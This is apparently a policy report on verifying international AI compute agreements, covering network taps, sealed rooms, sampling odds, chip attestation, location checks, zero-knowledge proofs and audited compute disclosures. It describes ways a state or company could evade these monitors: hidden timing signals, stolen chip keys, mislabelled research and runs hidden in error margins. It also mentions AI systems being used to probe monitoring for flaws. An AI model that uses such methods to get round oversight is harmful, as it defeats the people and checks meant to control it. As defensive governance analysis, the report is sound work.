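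The tap belongs to the relying state but handles the host's secrets, so the host needs to know exactly what it sends out. A splitter gives the host a copy of the outgoing signal to compare with its own calculation. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light, so the host's equipment converts the signal to electricity and sends it on with a new laser, at irregular intervals. The host could then alter the codes, so another splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the relying state's device, which checks that nothing has changed.

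The sealed room works on the same principle. It contains at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the relying state and one by a third party. All three receive the same records, and a result leaves the room only if all three produce it. The clusters need different parts and software, because comparing their results would not reveal a flaw common to all three.

Even a state's own AI chips may be too complex for it to trust completely. The state can give the chips only the inputs and keep the recorded output on a much simpler computer, which compares it with the chips' results. A corrupted chip has to do the calculation because it never receives the recorded output and so can't copy it.

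A dishonest machine could still disagree on purpose. Each deliberate fault could reveal one bit of information, because the relying state would see that no result came out. The two states would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

These precautions would have been useful in Iraq, where American technicians allegedly hid antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UN cameras. Under Cankaya's design, Iraq would have received a copy of everything the equipment sent over its cable, but would still have needed its own sensors to detect a hidden radio.

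### How many records to check

If a fraction p of the records is false and the relying state checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1 percent of the records false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Cankaya gives figures for other sample sizes:

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1 percent are false | Chance of detection if 0.1 percent are false |
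| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 26 percent |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9 percent | 63 percent |
| 3,000 | Practically 100 percent | 95 percent |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula. Cankaya estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day. A sample of 300 checks would be as informative about that fleet as about a much smaller one.

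But the guarantee applies to a share of the work, and a small share of a large fleet's work can be a lot of computation. About 32,000 chips like those in the earlier examples could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is 1 percent of the fleet of a state with 3.2 million chips.

Repeating the checks largely solves this problem. At 300 checks a day, the relying state would make 27,000 in 90 days. It would then have a 95 percent chance of catching the host even if only 0.011 percent of the records were false, which corresponds to the work of about 350 chips.

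These figures assume that the host can't predict which records the relying state will choose, that each record covers about the same amount of work, and that checking a false record always reveals it. If checking revealed a false record only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance, rather than 95 percent, of finding at least one when 1 percent of records are false.

The biggest assumption is that all the work leaves a record. Chips might train on data they already hold without sending much past the tap. Cankaya suggests two checks to catch this. One compares the recorded work with what the hardware could have done in the time, to see whether any capacity is unaccounted for. In the other, a device fills a machine's memory with random data and tests whether the machine can return pieces of it quickly, which shows that the memory had no room for anything else.

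The host could also try to send data around the tap, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep these hidden signals below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. That limit would stop a host from secretly moving a large training run, because moving the 10-terabyte run in the earlier example at one kilobit per second would take about 2,500 years.

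### A cheat who has to stay hidden

The sampling only has to detect cheating often enough to deter it. Cankaya borrows this idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied adversaries that cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Such an adversary does not cheat when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. If a state would lose 100 units by being caught and gain 40 by cheating, a detection rate above 40 percent is enough.

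A state trying to defeat the monitoring in secret lacks the advantage that attackers usually have in computer security. Most attackers can keep trying until they succeed once, but a single detected attempt would expose the state. It could practice in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment and use only the methods that worked. But it would still have to get past every layer of the real system each time and keep producing believable codes, because the relying state would notice if a tap went silent.

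Honest errors weaken this deterrent. If one check in a thousand failed for technical reasons, a relying state making 300 checks a day would see at least one failure on about a quarter of all days. Treating every failure as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring failures would let a cheat pass off violations as technical errors. Cankaya wants the states to agree beforehand on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end in a finding of either error or malice. The proposal doesn't specify the steps.

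The deterrent is also weakest when a state has the most to gain from cheating. A state that expected a decisive and lasting lead might accept almost any penalty, or might openly disconnect the taps and race. Disconnecting them would alert the relying state, but that would help only if it had time to act. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a response within a few days could be too slow if AI progress had become extremely fast by then, and that a cheating state might use millions of AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring.

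### Declared and undeclared computing

Taps can monitor only the data centers where someone has installed them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the American research organization RAND, therefore separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared work, the relying state has to know whether the host did what it reported and whether that work followed the rules. Undeclared work could happen in a known data center alongside the reported work, or in a hidden one.

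The paper considers the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months and describes six layers of monitoring. If fully developed, each layer could cover all of these problems.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features built into AI chips | Chips that record and sign their own work | Fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
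| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | The totals are approximate |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff who report violations | A state can choose loyal staff |
| Interviews | Staff who give something away | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The taps and sealed room would cover declared work and much of the undeclared work at known sites. For hidden data centers, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Chips already in circulation would be harder to trace.

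A sensible cheat would choose the option least likely to be detected. If the taps had a 95 percent chance of exposing a secret run at a declared site, and the other methods had a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the cheat would build a hidden site. Improving the taps to 99 percent would then not raise the chance of catching the cheat.

Using several layers can make up for the weakness of each. Three independent methods that each had a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site would together have a 66 percent chance. But the three layers that depend on people may well fail together, because a state that screens and watches its staff closely weakens all three.

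A violation is also more likely to be reported when more people are involved. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so a secret project may need fewer people than these counts suggest.

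### A sealed room or a neutral building

Cankaya puts the sealed room inside the host's own data center so that confidential records never leave it, even in encrypted form. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, prefer a separate data center in a neutral country. Both states would inspect and monitor the building, and normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. The host's own data centers would still produce codes for their traffic. The host would bring the matching records to the neutral building, where computers would test and then delete them.

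A neutral building could spare a state with 50 data centers from needing 50 sealed rooms, each of which could leak. The relying state might also trust a building outside the host's territory more easily. But the host would have to send its most valuable records abroad, to a building that the local government could seize. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked. They think construction could start immediately, but admit that no publicly known method would make such a building secure against the most capable governments.

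Harack and colleagues also consider letting people examine records when the automatic tests are inconclusive. An examiner could report only a yes or a no, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. Nobody can wipe a person's memory, so in the extreme case the examiner might have to live and work in isolation for years afterwards. They think this would be unworkable in most situations, though states might keep it as a last resort for saving an important agreement.

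Even with a neutral building, the host's data centers would still need guards and inspectors, because somebody would have to install the taps there and make sure that no cable bypassed them.

### Are coarse totals enough?

Cankaya argues that totals alone, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the share of computing power that goes to training, are too weak to rule out secret development. They also provide little evidence of whether a state has followed more detailed rules, such as a requirement to use only approved models or a ban on certain uses. The proposed system therefore records enough to identify each pass through a model.

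There is a good case for simpler monitoring. A relying state that fears a sudden leap past a threshold wants to know whether the host has enough unexplained computing power for a dangerous run, and may not care what customers ask a chatbot. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of a state's known computing power the monitors can account for, the less remains for prohibited work. They also think aggregate figures could reassure rivals about military hardware that a government would refuse to have monitored in detail.

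Analog sensors could provide such totals. If power readings could account for a cluster's work to within 5 percent, the work of 5,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 would be unexplained. Those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, well below a threshold of 10^26. In a cluster of a million chips, the work of 50,000 would be unexplained, and those chips could exceed the threshold in the same period. Coarse totals may therefore be adequate for a state far below the threshold, which is also the state most likely to want a certificate.

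It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues say that detailed power readings can't yet reliably show what kind of work a data center is running, even when no one is trying to disguise it. Automated AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues fear, could also look like ordinary use in the totals.

Part of the disagreement goes away if the evidence is detailed but the published claim is coarse. The sealed room could re-run individual records and report only that it found no training above X. Because the room can run new tests on old records, the certified state should still require its own approval for each new test and limit how often the relying state can repeat one with a different threshold. Otherwise the relying state could narrow down the exact size of a training run, as with the plutonium test.

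The sample certificate is also technically difficult. When a data center only answers requests, monitors can put taps around groups of a few hundred chips, because little data needs to cross the boundary. Chips exchange far more data during training. Cankaya says monitoring it would require either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on much faster links. It may therefore be easier to certify that a site did no training at all than that it did no training above X.

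### What engineers had built by late 2026

The basic components exist. Stock exchanges already use devices that copy and time-stamp their network traffic, and Cankaya cites a system in Frankfurt with 60 of them. Cankaya has also exactly reproduced the arithmetic of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, by simulating the order in which the original chips added numbers.

The complete system doesn't exist yet. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo was building a pilot that combined network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing was operating a testbed in which a government-funded team tried to defeat the monitoring. That team controlled the test plan and published its results, including failures. This arrangement is promising because a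 company testing its own product has little reason to look for embarrassing flaws.

A single rack is far smaller than a national fleet, and the standard for success is high. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an earlier essay, sets out three conditions, at least one of which must be met for confidence that checks on data centers meant only for running models would substantially slow training. The checks would have to account for more than 95 percent of the computing, or operators would have to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-running would have to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 percent. According to the essay, no known prototype had reached any of these levels.

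Many practical questions also remain. Cankaya doesn't yet know how best to install the taps securely, how to power them, or where to put the relying state's receiving equipment. Nobody has built a tamper-resistant version of the device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. Harack and colleagues think full monitoring of data centers would take a few years of serious effort.

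More people were working on these problems by 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. In July, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

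### What the guards would learn

Cankaya's design protects models, code and customers' data well, at least in theory. It does much less to hide the information an attacker would need to sabotage the data center. Cankaya expects someone to continuously monitor who enters a data center and which devices they touch. Inspectors would also check cables, sensors and enclosures, and guards would protect the perimeter.

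| Targetable detail | Who could learn it |
| --- | --- |
| Sites and their layout | Inspectors, guards and anyone who installs a tap |
| Power and cooling links | Inspectors who check for hidden signals on power lines, and perhaps those who walk past the cooling plant |
| Software flaws | Mostly nobody, unless the sealed room leaks |
| Key staff | Guards who record visitors |
| Training data and model files | Only computers in the sealed room, if it works as intended |
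| Timing of training runs | The relying state, if the flow of codes shows when a site is busy |

The host could hide some of the timing by releasing codes at a steady rate. As a precaution against corrupt inspectors, Cankaya suggests multinational inspection teams whose members watch one another. The host could insist on such teams too, but even honest inspectors would remember how to reach the power supply.

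Limits on hidden signals also protect large files much better than short facts. A trillion-parameter model is far too big to leak a few bits at a time, but a building's coordinates, to the nearest arcsecond, fit into 40 bits. Cankaya accepts that some data may leak from the host's servers, but warns that even a few bits leaking from the sealed room could matter.

Baker and colleagues are less worried about disclosing locations. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped the other side choose targets. They suggest that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk for data centers too. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because both countries had missiles on submarines that would have survived an attack on their bases, while a state with a few large data centers could lose most of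 its AI program at once.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to monitor chips without knowing where they are. Inspectors from both sides would examine a small data center built into a shipping container, and the host would then move it to a secret location. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that its chips were following the rules. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. Sensor readings might give the location away, and every repair could mean bringing the container back for another inspection.

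A container may hold enough chips to run a model but not enough to train a very large one. Harack and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because two states could keep AI development in large data centers at known locations and run their military models in hidden containers. A state that broke the agreement would put its development sites at risk, but an attacker could not expect to destroy the other side's working AI systems in a first strike. This might make both states more cautious, but only by leaving their development programs exposed to the kind of attack the certificate was meant to prevent.

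## Chips and mathematical proofs that vouch for computing use

Cankaya's design puts network taps around AI chips because it assumes that two rival states will never both trust the same chip. If they did, much of that equipment would be unnecessary. Recent AI chips can already produce attestations, which a certifier could use to check how much computing a state has done. Some cryptographers want to avoid trusting chips altogether by having the owner prove mathematically what was computed.

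### How a chip signs a report

The maker puts a secret key into each chip during manufacture. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the chip's signature, but not to forge it. The maker also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to one of its chips.

When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change runs first. It hashes the next program, stores the hash, and then starts that program. Each program does the same for the one after it. Engineers call this measured boot, and a change to any of these programs would change the stored hashes.

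To get a report, the certifier sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs together with the stored codes. The certifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the codes with those of approved software. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) explains that such a report can show that a chip is a real Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Secure enclaves extend the report to the code running inside them. Aarne proposes extending it to a whole data center, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could view. Those cameras would be a problem for a state that fears sabotage. Only the certifier should see these reports, because even a single chip's report could help an attacker if it shows out-of-date software, which points to flaws the owner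 has not fixed.

### Using signed reports for the sample certificate

The sample certificate covers training runs above X operations at declared sites. Chip makers could add software that counts a chip's operations and signs the count. An enclave could then combine the counts and release only a yes or no. The software would also have to record which chips worked together, because one run on 50,000 chips and fifty runs on 1,000 chips each can have the same total.

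*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a less demanding method, in which the certifier confirms entries in a register of the chips' work until too few unconfirmed hours remain for a banned run. With chips like those in the earlier examples, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so it would have to account for at least 68 percent of them. These figures assume that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed. If the operator could reach full speed, the run would take only 28 million chip-hours, and the site would have to account for 87 percent.

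Chips could also attest that they are running software that slows their connections. *Mechanisms* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links are enough for answering customers, but training across groups requires repeatedly exchanging updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange of 2 terabytes would take about four and a half hours over a link of one gigabit a second, and a large run normally needs many thousands of exchanges. The certifier could then rule out large training runs without reading any logs. However, developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the slow links might have to be made even slower over time.

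These methods don't cover chips that don't report. The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought in over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. In one cluster, that many chips of the kind in the earlier examples could perform 10^26 operations in less than a week. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, so this is an upper limit, but it shows how much a certificate could miss. A state that designs its own chips can also leave out the reporting feature.

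According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current enclaves are also typically impractical for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, which take up several terabytes of memory. An enclave can add up the logs of a large run, but the run itself has to happen outside it.

### How far away is the chip?

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A quick reply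 to a nearby server shows that the chip isn't far from that server.

Several servers together can narrow down a chip's location. Fewer than 500 are needed for good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill of that name, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles and calls the results nearly perfect for identifying the country. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The two figures are compatible because the first is a median and the second is a best case.

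A certificate could state only that a chip is within a given country. For example, Wichita, Kansas, is more than 900 kilometers from any American border. A chip that answered a server there within 5 milliseconds would be at most 750 kilometers away, even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it would have to be in the United States. The certifier would publish only that every registered chip had answered in time. It should keep secret the timings measured by other servers, because together they could place a chip within an area of about 1,250 square miles. That area is too large for aiming a missile, but an analyst could use it to choose which satellite images to search.

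The method works less well near borders. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are less than 20 miles apart, so a certifier might not be able to tell which country a chip was in. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* offers an even coarser claim, that a chip is in North America rather than northeast Asia.

Knowing which country a chip is in is often enough to catch smugglers. CSET's researchers reviewed five kinds of location check and found that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did, one of the researchers told Tavenner.

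The sample certificate needs more than confirmation that a chip is "within this country", because the chip could be at a declared site or a hidden one, and its user could be renting it from abroad. To link chips to declared sites, the certifier would need either inspectors or more precise locations, which the certified state wants to hide.

### American proposals at the end of 2026

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require security checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Options include timed signals and periodic audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a smuggler might be able to move things before the auditors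 arrive.

In March, the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which covers over 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date, and the attestation behind the tool works only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Voltgrid News reported.

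On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his approval was the last one needed. Congress had not passed the defense bill by December 4.

Even if it becomes law, the Chip Security Act would do little to support a certificate between the United States and China. It covers chips that American companies export, so it would not require reports from data centers in the United States. In China, it would not cover domestically made chips, and smugglers would have a strong motive to block reports from the chips they bring in. It could be more useful in other countries, where either state might rent computing power to get around an agreement.

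### When the owner is the one being checked

Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken the protection of commercial secure enclaves. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to stop such attacks.

That is a defensible answer for most customers. A bank that rents a server mainly worries about hackers and other tenants, and a cloud company would ruin its business by attacking its own machines. In arms control, the suspect is the owner of the chips, which keeps them in its own building and can attack them for as long as it likes with the help of a government's laboratories.

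With one stolen key, a chip's owner could sign false reports of light work while the real chip trained a model, or make the chip appear to be somewhere else. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the keys "unextractable", but GeoComply has an interest in selling location checks. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think someone with physical access might be able to extract them. They propose identifying each chip by small quirks in its hardware, and their method recognized up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. This may solve the problem for location checks, but a fingerprint identifies only the chip, not the software it is running.

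Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks enclaves are probably good enough to protect commercial models, but calls it potentially "foolhardy" to rely on them against the United States or China. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data center, which would keep the equipment out of the suspect's possession.

Another option is to guard the chip physically. *Mechanisms* describes a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. *Mechanisms* estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. But a state that fears sabotage would hesitate to install thousands of self-destruct devices in its data centers, since a rival that learned to trigger them could destroy the chips without firing missiles. A case that only recorded tampering would be safer for the owner, although the certifier might discover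 a theft too late.

### Whose chip is it?

Even a perfect enclave would require trust in its maker. Nvidia could certify a key that doesn't belong to a real chip, or build a hidden function into a real chip, and the American government might order it to do either.

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch, as CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out. But Chinese officials have warned Nvidia about tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. Recent developments are unlikely to reassure them, because Fleet Intelligence supports audits by the US Commerce Department and Nvidia has announced a new national security team, whose members have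 government experience and will work with the intelligence community.

The effect of these ties depends on which state is certified. If China opened its Nvidia chips to a certifier, Washington could probably trust the signatures, provided nobody had stolen a key, but China would worry that the chips were also sending information to the government most likely to attack them. If the United States were certified, Beijing would have to accept an American company's word about American data centers. If China used Chinese chips instead, Washington would have to trust a Chinese company's signatures.

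### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications of big tables of numbers, and the results are much easier to check than to calculate. Suppose the owner says that table A times table B equals table C:

```
A = 1 2    B = 5 6    C = 19 22
    3 4        7 8        43 50
```

The checker picks random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies B by them, which gives 17 and 23. Multiplying A by 17 and 23 gives 63 and 143. Multiplying C by 1 and 2 should give the same answer, and it does. If the owner had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the second number would have been 145 instead of 143. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about a trillion multiplications, while this check takes about 300 million.

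The checker in this example sees the tables. In a zero-knowledge proof, the owner instead seals them with commitments before it sees the random numbers, so it can't tailor the tables to those numbers. The check then uses disguised versions of the hidden numbers in the tables.

A proof of running a model shows that a particular sealed model produced a given output from a given input. It can hide the model's parameters and, if the owner wishes, the input. A proof of training shows that a sealed set of data and a sealed starting point produced a sealed model after a stated number of steps. In most systems the checker still learns the model's general structure, including its size. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions two research groups, at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, that are extending such proofs to the amount of computation used in training, which is the quantity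 in the sample certificate.

As with the warhead passports, a proof is only as reliable as its inputs. If training started from an already trained model, the proof would leave out most of the computing. The two states could prevent this by requiring training to start from random numbers that neither side chose alone. They would find it harder to rule out that a larger, undeclared model wrote the training data. The owner could also run a hundred experiments and provide a proof only for the one that used the least computing. Most importantly, a proof that one run was small does not rule out other runs.

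### The cost of a proof

Proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Proofs of training were much further behind. Kaizen, a system from the same year, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters.

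A step that small takes on the order of 10^10 operations. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 10^26 operations would take one machine hundreds of billions of years. A method a million times faster would still take it hundreds of thousands of years.

Proofs of running a model have improved faster. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers narrowed the gap over the previous two years, and that proving a frontier model's answers as it produces them is increasingly plausible in the coming years. Proofs of a whole frontier training run look much further off.

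Random sampling would reduce the computation needed for proofs. Suppose a proof took 1,000 times as much computation as the step it covered, and a run had a million steps. Proving every step would take as much computation as 1,000 runs. Proving 300 steps chosen at random would add only 30 percent to the run's computation, and would be as likely to catch a cheat as 300 of Cankaya's checks.

### Trusting the maker or trusting the inputs

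The two methods ask each state to believe different things.

| | Signed reports from chips | Zero-knowledge proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The certified state must believe | The chips send nothing beyond the agreed report, and the maker won't help its government to attack | The proof software leaks nothing |
| The relying state must believe | The maker certified only genuine chips, and the owner has not stolen a key | The sealed records describe the real work, and nobody has secretly broken the mathematics |

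Zero-knowledge proofs are better for a state that fears attack, because it can make them on its own machines with software that both sides have inspected, and no foreign company needs access to its data centers. The state relying on the proofs is less protected, because a cheat can enter false records and then produce a valid proof about them.

The methods could be combined. Chips could sign the logs that a proof depends on, but the relying state would then have to trust the chip maker again. Network taps could supply the sealed records instead, without relying on the chip maker's signature, but somebody would again have to enter the data center to install the taps.

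## Audited reports of how AI companies use their computing power

An outside auditor could also check a company's records of its computing, much as accountants check its finances. The AI Futures Project, which researches and forecasts AI progress, published two connected proposals for such audits in November 2026. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) argues for them, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026), published a week later, sets out the steps. A verified compute allocation disclosure is a regular report of how a company divides its computing power, checked by a third-party auditor.

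Lifland, Dean and Larsen want AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. A company that says it is slowing down can't easily prove it, so its competitors have little reason to follow. Rival governments have the same problem. The proposals are mainly about companies, but the reports would include the share of computing power that goes to AI research, which a certificate between states could also cover. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among what outsiders could verify now or in the near future.

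### From a log to a published share

Suppose a researcher uses 500 chips for two days to test a new training method. The company's software logs 24,000 chip-hours, along with the researcher's name, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. If an AI agent started the job, the software logs which agent it was. For a customer's request, it logs the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the exchange will be used for training. It also logs the text unless the company has promised not to keep it.

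The company then converts all its chips to one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100. The conversion rate affects the share of computing power reported for each use. For example, a company could do research on 40,000 new chips and serve customers on 100,000 H100s. If it counts each new chip as 2.5 H100s, research takes half of its computing power. If it counts each new chip as two H100s, research takes 44 percent, although the chips are doing the same work.

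Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories, mainly by whether a job helps to make AI more capable. The company also estimates how much of its computing power is idle, including spare chips, broken machines and new racks that it hasn't started using.

Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish the resulting shares about every two weeks. The report would also give the conversion rates, the methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. It would describe perhaps 30 research projects that the company says don't advance capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power. If a tenth of the computing power in that category really went to capability research, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project, though readers would still have to recognize it from the company's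 own description.

According to Lifland, the auditor has to check that the computing it can see matches the reported shares, and also look for computing it can't see. Suppose a company reports that it uses 20 percent of its 100,000 chips for research, but it has another 20,000 undisclosed chips that it uses only for research. The true share is a third. The auditor therefore has to verify how many chips the company has as well as how it uses them.

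Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry penalties. They would start by putting the figures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later move them to financial filings or a binding regulation. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures much more carefully if they could be held liable for mistakes.

### What a slowdown would look like

Dean and Larsen compare two example reports, one from a company developing AI at full speed and one from the same company after it slows down. The shares below come from the version on the AI Futures Project's blog.

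| Use of computing power | Full speed | Slowed down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research, including customers' exchanges used for training | 66 percent | 20 percent |
| Other work for customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Other research, such as safety | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

The company keeps its chips busy and serves many more customers, which should make a slowdown easier to afford. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and would use it to set up stronger rules. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

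### An error of about 6 percent

Dean and Larsen think that a slowdown would give companies strong incentives to cheat, and that their own basic method would not be robust enough to verify the slowdown. They list seven kinds of attack, most of which target the logging. They are especially worried about two others, because a company could carry them out without explicitly lying. It could move research to computing power outside the company, for instance by having another company's AI model do the work, or it could label capability research as something else.

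Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the gap between a company's reported and true use of computing power to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure to cheat. This is a forecast for a proposed system, based on arguments about how companies might cheat and how auditors could respond, and not an error rate measured in real audits. A reported research share of 20 percent could really be 26 percent if the 6 percent refers to all of the company's computing power, or about 21 percent if it refers only to the reported share. A cautious state relying on the report would assume 26 percent.

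Even on that assumption, the report could easily distinguish a company that uses 66 percent of its computing power for capability research from one that uses 20 percent. It would be much less useful for the sample certificate, which covers individual training runs. In a fleet of a million chips like those in the earlier examples, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 48 days. More frequent reports would not necessarily expose such a run, because a company could hide it in the margin of error of one report after another.

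The network taps and sealed rooms described earlier could reduce the error, but they would bring more outsiders and equipment into the data centers.

### What counts as capability research

The hardest judgment is which jobs to count. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. A company may build a tool for customers and then use it to speed up its own research. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes.

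*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, the slowdown should hold even if companies rename or rearrange their work to get around the limit, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job.

Counting everything an AI company does would pass all three tests. But it would leave no room for safety research and would discourage companies from giving the public access to their models, which Westover and Sheffield think spreads power and information more widely. They therefore propose exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. Auditors could drop one or both exceptions if they found them too hard to apply.

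When in doubt, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. This makes sense for a cap, but it could make a certificate alarm the rival government it is meant to reassure. For example, a broad definition might put capability research at 40 percent of computing power when the true share is 25 percent. Two states could avoid this by agreeing on the definition before they set the limit.

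Westover and Sheffield also treat jobs that need little computing power as negligible. This is reasonable when calculating a percentage, since a job that uses a thousandth of the fleet hardly changes the total. But Arnold's objection to measuring computing power applies here too, because a small experiment can lead to a much better algorithm.

A simpler rule would avoid some of these disputes. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, includes a pause during which companies might have to use all their computing power to run models. The auditor would then mainly have to establish that nobody was training, which Cankaya also considers easier to monitor. However, the auditor would still have to check whether a model supposedly serving customers was doing research for the company.

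### What the reports would reveal

The published shares contain very little information that would help an attacker choose a target. They don't show where the company's data centers are, how it powers and cools them, or who works there. A company with one enormous data center and a company with 50 small ones could publish identical reports.

The main exception is that the figures could reveal timing. If a company reported a research share of 20 percent in one report and 35 percent in the next, a rival could guess that a large training run had begun. To avoid this, the company could publish less often, or report only that the share was below 25 percent. Public reports aren't essential. Lifland would like companies to publish their figures, but considers the auditor's verification more important.

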